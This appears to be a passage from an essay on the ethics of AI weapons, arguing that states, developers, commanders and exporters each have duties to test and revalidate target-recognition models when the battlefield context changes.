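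Why time is short also matters. A government that has watched a hostile army on its border for five years could have collected pictures of its own buses and tractors. If it didn't, its people may still need the weapon, and they shouldn't lose their defense because of its negligence. But the government failed in its duty before the war and now has to catch up as fast as it can.

A state that starts a war usually can't claim it had no time to revalidate, since it chooses the date. An army that invokes an emergency in its first week of fighting can't still do so in its sixth month, because by then it has had time to film thousands of vehicles. Ukraine's engineers have shown that a country at war can collect data and retrain models quickly, so it should also be able to run at least some tests in the same period.

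### Who owes the duty

*Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* points out that the law of war developed around weapons whose behavior commanders could understand and predict. When such a weapon goes wrong, the cause is usually misuse, damage or a mistake during development or procurement. When a model fails because the theater has changed, the developer may have built what the contract required, and the commander may have followed the manual. Each could assume that someone else had checked whether the weapon suited the new theater.

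To prevent this, one party has to make sure that the test takes place, and it should be the state whose forces will use the weapon. The state decides where to fight, and it can pay for testers and obtain images that no company could. Simpson and Müller likewise conclude that the public has a responsibility to regulate how companies design and make these weapons. A state can hire a contractor to run the test, but it still has to make sure that the contractor runs it properly.

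Developers have a duty to tell the state honestly what they know, including where the training images came from and which conditions the images don't cover. They should also deliver a model that others can test. Regan and Davidovic note that AI weapons often contain components from several sources, which makes it difficult to assemble data for testing all of them. A company that supplies only the detector may never learn where the army will use it, so it can't have a duty to test it for each theater. But it can still warn the buyer if, for example, it has never tested the detector in snow.

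Commanders rarely have the staff to test a weapon on thousands of vehicles, but they should ask whether the existing tests cover the place and season they face, and restrict or refuse the weapon if the tests don't. They may also be the first to see that conditions have changed, for example when families return to a town. If a commander reports this and headquarters does nothing, the state still has the duty to test, but the commander has to decide whether to keep using the weapon there.

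An exporter is in a harder position because the buyer chooses the theater, sometimes years after the sale. The exporter should tell the buyer which conditions its tests covered and make a local test a condition of the sale. If the buyer has no testers, the exporter should help run the test or sell a version that requires human confirmation. It should refuse the sale if it has good reason to expect the buyer to use the weapon among civilians without testing it.

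Buyers may not want a foreign supplier to see their military data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose international standards, including thresholds for how well a model must perform when its context changes. Each government would use its own personnel to validate its weapons. An exporter could then require a buyer to meet the standards without seeing the buyer's images. The exporter would still have to trust the buyer's report of the result, unless the two agreed to let an outside tester check it.
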